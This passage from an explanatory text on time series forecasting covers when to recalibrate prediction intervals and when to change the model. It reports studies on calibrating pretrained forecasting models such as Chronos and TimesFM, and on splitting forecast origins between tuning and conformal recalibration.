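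Changing the model is also better when the spread differs between weekdays, because recalibrating with one factor per horizon leaves the intervals for the most variable days too narrow. The same is true at long horizons, where there may be too few past errors to recalibrate with. But if the point forecasts are as good as those of the alternatives and the width is wrong by a steady factor, recalibration is quicker and doesn't require knowing the cause.

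Pretrained models often also benefit from calibration. *A Survey of Post-Training in Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) describes calibration as a lightweight layer that corrects coverage without retraining. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) measured the benefit for 14 models. It used the earliest 20% of forecasts on each dataset to measure how often actual values fell below each stated percentile, then relabelled the percentiles to match. On a dataset of daily road traffic in Seattle, this raised the coverage of Chronos-2's 90% intervals from 77% to 91%.

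Across 42 dataset configurations, relabelling cut the average calibration error by 37% when all horizons were pooled, but by only 19% when each horizon was measured separately. The method applies the same correction to every horizon, so it can't fix calibration errors that cancel out between short and long horizons. Correcting each horizon separately can fix them if there are enough past forecast errors.

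Gains also depended on how bad the original intervals were. Relabelling removed 51% to 62% of the pooled error for Chronos-T5, Sundial and TimesFM-2.5, but only 9% to 24% for the Moirai and Chronos-Bolt models. When horizons were measured separately, relabelling reduced the error in 62% of model-dataset combinations, so a forecaster should check that the correction helps on later data before using it.

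Pretrained models also leave more data for recalibration. *Foundation models for time series forecasting* (Achour, Bouher and colleagues, 2025) compared them with statistical models and gradient-boosted trees, using split conformal prediction for all of them. The monthly M3 series in the study have 66 observations. A model that trains on 80% of them leaves 13 for calibration, too few for a 95% interval, while a pretrained model that uses 32 as context leaves 34. The paper found that the pretrained models gave more reliable intervals when data were scarce, partly because their point forecasts were better.

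A forecaster who both tunes the model and recalibrates its intervals needs separate origins for each step, because errors from the origins used for tuning tend to be too small. In the Peyton Manning example, tuning on the first five one-year forecasts leaves only four whose test dates don't overlap with those used for tuning. Four errors are just enough to build an 80% conformal interval, whose width is set by the largest error, but no forecasts remain to test it. For one-year forecasts of this series, the data are better used for choosing the trend prior and comparing models. For 30-day forecasts, the same eight years provide about 170 origins, enough to tune, recalibrate and test on separate dates.
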